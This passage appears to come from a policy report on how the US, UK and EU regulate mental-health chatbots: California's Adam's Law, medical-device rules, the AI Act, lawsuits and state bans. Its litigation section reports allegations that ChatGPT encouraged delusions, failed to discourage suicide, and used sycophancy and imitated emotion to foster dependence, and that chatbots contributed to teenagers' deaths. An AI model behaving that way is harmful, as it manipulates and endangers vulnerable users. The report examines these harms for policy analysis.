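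The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires a company facing a credible and imminent threat of self-harm either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. This is more flexible than Lecher's account, which said companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat. The company may notify the parent only if doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child about the notification. The exception for serious harm could protect a gay teenager in a hostile home if the company knows enough about the family to use it.

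If the company notifies a parent this way, or learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. In the second case, it must also notify a parent where practicable. However, the law bans selling children's data and using what they type to target adverts. Memory of past conversations is off by default.

Adam's Law addresses validity, bias and privacy, but loosely. From July 2027, a company must assess the risk of physical and psychological harm, privacy intrusion and unlawful discrimination before it releases a new chatbot to children. It must describe its evaluation methods and, if it used only public benchmarks, explain why. Independent audits begin by 2029, but companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The full audit reports stay confidential, and the public sees only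 a summary. The law sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require sensitivity to be similar across groups.

The penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Harmed children and their parents can also sue.

The law deletes SB 243's special protections for minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements start six months later, which appears to leave a gap. The general duty to have a suicide protocol continues throughout.

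### What a developer must prove before sale

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent largely by the maker's claims. An app sold to treat an anxiety disorder is a device, but the same app sold to help people relax may count as a general wellness product, and the FDA doesn't apply its device rules to those if the risk is low. Device law doesn't normally apply to a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT either, because OpenAI doesn't sell it as a treatment for depression, even though many people use it for that purpose.

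The FDA has no separate rules for therapy chatbots and applies its ordinary device rules according to risk. In November 2025 it asked a committee of outside advisers what evidence and monitoring a generative AI device for mental health would need, starting with a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression. It had not authorised any such device at that point, but it had authorised other mental health software. For example, in 2024 it cleared Rejoyn for adults already taking antidepressants. Rejoyn combines brain-training exercises with fixed lessons, so clinicians can check all its content in advance.

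Device review is the strongest legal test of validity, because the developer must show that the product is safe and effective for a stated use. Review can also reveal bias. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends, but does not require, reporting an AI device's performance for different demographic groups. The cost of review encourages companies to label their products as wellness tools instead. Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the app's closure largely on the cost and difficulty of meeting FDA requirements.

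Adam's Law closes part of this gap for children. A companion chatbot may not try to diagnose or treat a child unless it is designed for that purpose and regulated under both FDA device law and HIPAA, so labeling it a wellness product would no longer be enough.

Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, published guidance on digital mental health technology in February 2025. Under the guidance, a product is a medical device if it has a medical purpose and does enough to achieve it, so a digital leaflet about anxiety doesn't qualify but software that assesses symptoms may. Makers of devices in the lowest risk class can register them without an outside assessment. Limbic Access, a chatbot that collects information from people referring themselves for NHS talking therapy, is in a higher class that requires one.

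Intended purpose also determines whether software falls under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is usually in class IIa or above, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, which is plausible for a tool that assesses suicide risk.

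An AI device that needs this outside assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Its developer must meet standards for accuracy and human oversight and examine the training data for bias. The Act lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or sexual orientation, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This eases the conflict between privacy and fairness audits, but people may still be unwilling to supply the data. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them by up to a year.

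The AI Act also has gaps. It bans most systems that infer students' emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, but the ban doesn't cover software that reads their essays and search queries. A general-purpose chatbot not intended for medical use must disclose that it is AI, and the makers of the most powerful models must manage large-scale risks. Neither duty requires a company to prove that its chatbot responds well to a suicidal user.

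### Lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026). The most important ruling so far came in Megan Garcia's Florida lawsuit, which alleged that the Character.AI app had caused her 14-year-old son's death. The company argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all her claims.

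In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also held that the app was a product insofar as the claims concerned design defects, such as the alleged lack of age checks, rather than ideas it expressed. She ruled only on whether the case could continue, not on whether the allegations were true.

The parties announced a settlement in principle in January 2026, before trial, and the plaintiffs permanently dismissed the case that October. Three other family suits against the company also ended in settlements and permanent dismissals. The company had filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October. The terms of the Garcia settlement are not on the court record, and the question about speech remains open.

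Most of the pending cases are against OpenAI. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT contributed to their son's suicide, and OpenAI denies causing his death. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, including by encouraging delusions and failing to discourage suicide. They also allege that it used sycophancy and imitated emotion to make users dependent. Four individuals sued on the same day as the eight states, backed by an advocacy group that had supported about a dozen earlier suits. Moen reports that no court had ruled on the states' claims by late October. The December order to release the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT records did not concern liability.

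Another lawsuit would test the rules on who may offer therapy. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports a claim that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. If a court agreed, a general-purpose chatbot could violate licensing rules regardless of how its maker described it.

Lawsuits can deal with failures that no statute anticipated, but only after someone has been harmed. They are much better suited to dangerous conversations that left a transcript than to bias or missed cases, because a person whom a classifier failed to flag usually never finds out.

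### The case for and against bans

Supporters of the Illinois ban want to protect patients, especially children, from unqualified products and to protect the jobs of the state's mental health workers, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois enacts act prohibiting AI therapy* (2025). Job protection is a poor reason to deny someone care, but the case for protecting patients is serious. Users can't easily judge whether a chatbot's advice is sound, and a licensed therapist who gives dangerous advice can lose their licence. Commercial therapy chatbots did poorly in tests by Moore and colleagues, which supports requiring companies to prove their products are safe first.

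Opponents argue that bans take away the only help some people have. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warns in *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that Nevada could deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. Unsupervised use has not been proven safe or effective, but the worry about access is reasonable because so many people go without care.

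A ban may also push people towards worse products. Someone in Nevada who can't use a therapy chatbot can still use ChatGPT, which was not built for therapy. Utah's approach avoids this problem, but it lets companies sell chatbots before anyone has shown that they help.

The Illinois Act is hardest to defend where it forbids supervised use. The encouraging results of the Therabot trial came from a chatbot that clinicians supervised closely. A licensed psychologist in Illinois apparently couldn't offer the same arrangement, because the Act bars any therapeutic communication between AI and a client. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would create a limited exemption for research.

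Other states should ban false claims to be a therapist, as Nevada and Tennessee do, because such bans take little away from patients. A better rule than Illinois's ban on the service itself would let licensed clinicians use chatbots that have passed a controlled trial, provided the clinicians monitor the conversations and report serious harms. Developers would also have to publish results for each major group of patients. This rule would not directly help people without a clinician, so a state that adopted it would still need to pay for other help, such as crisis lines and low-cost human support.
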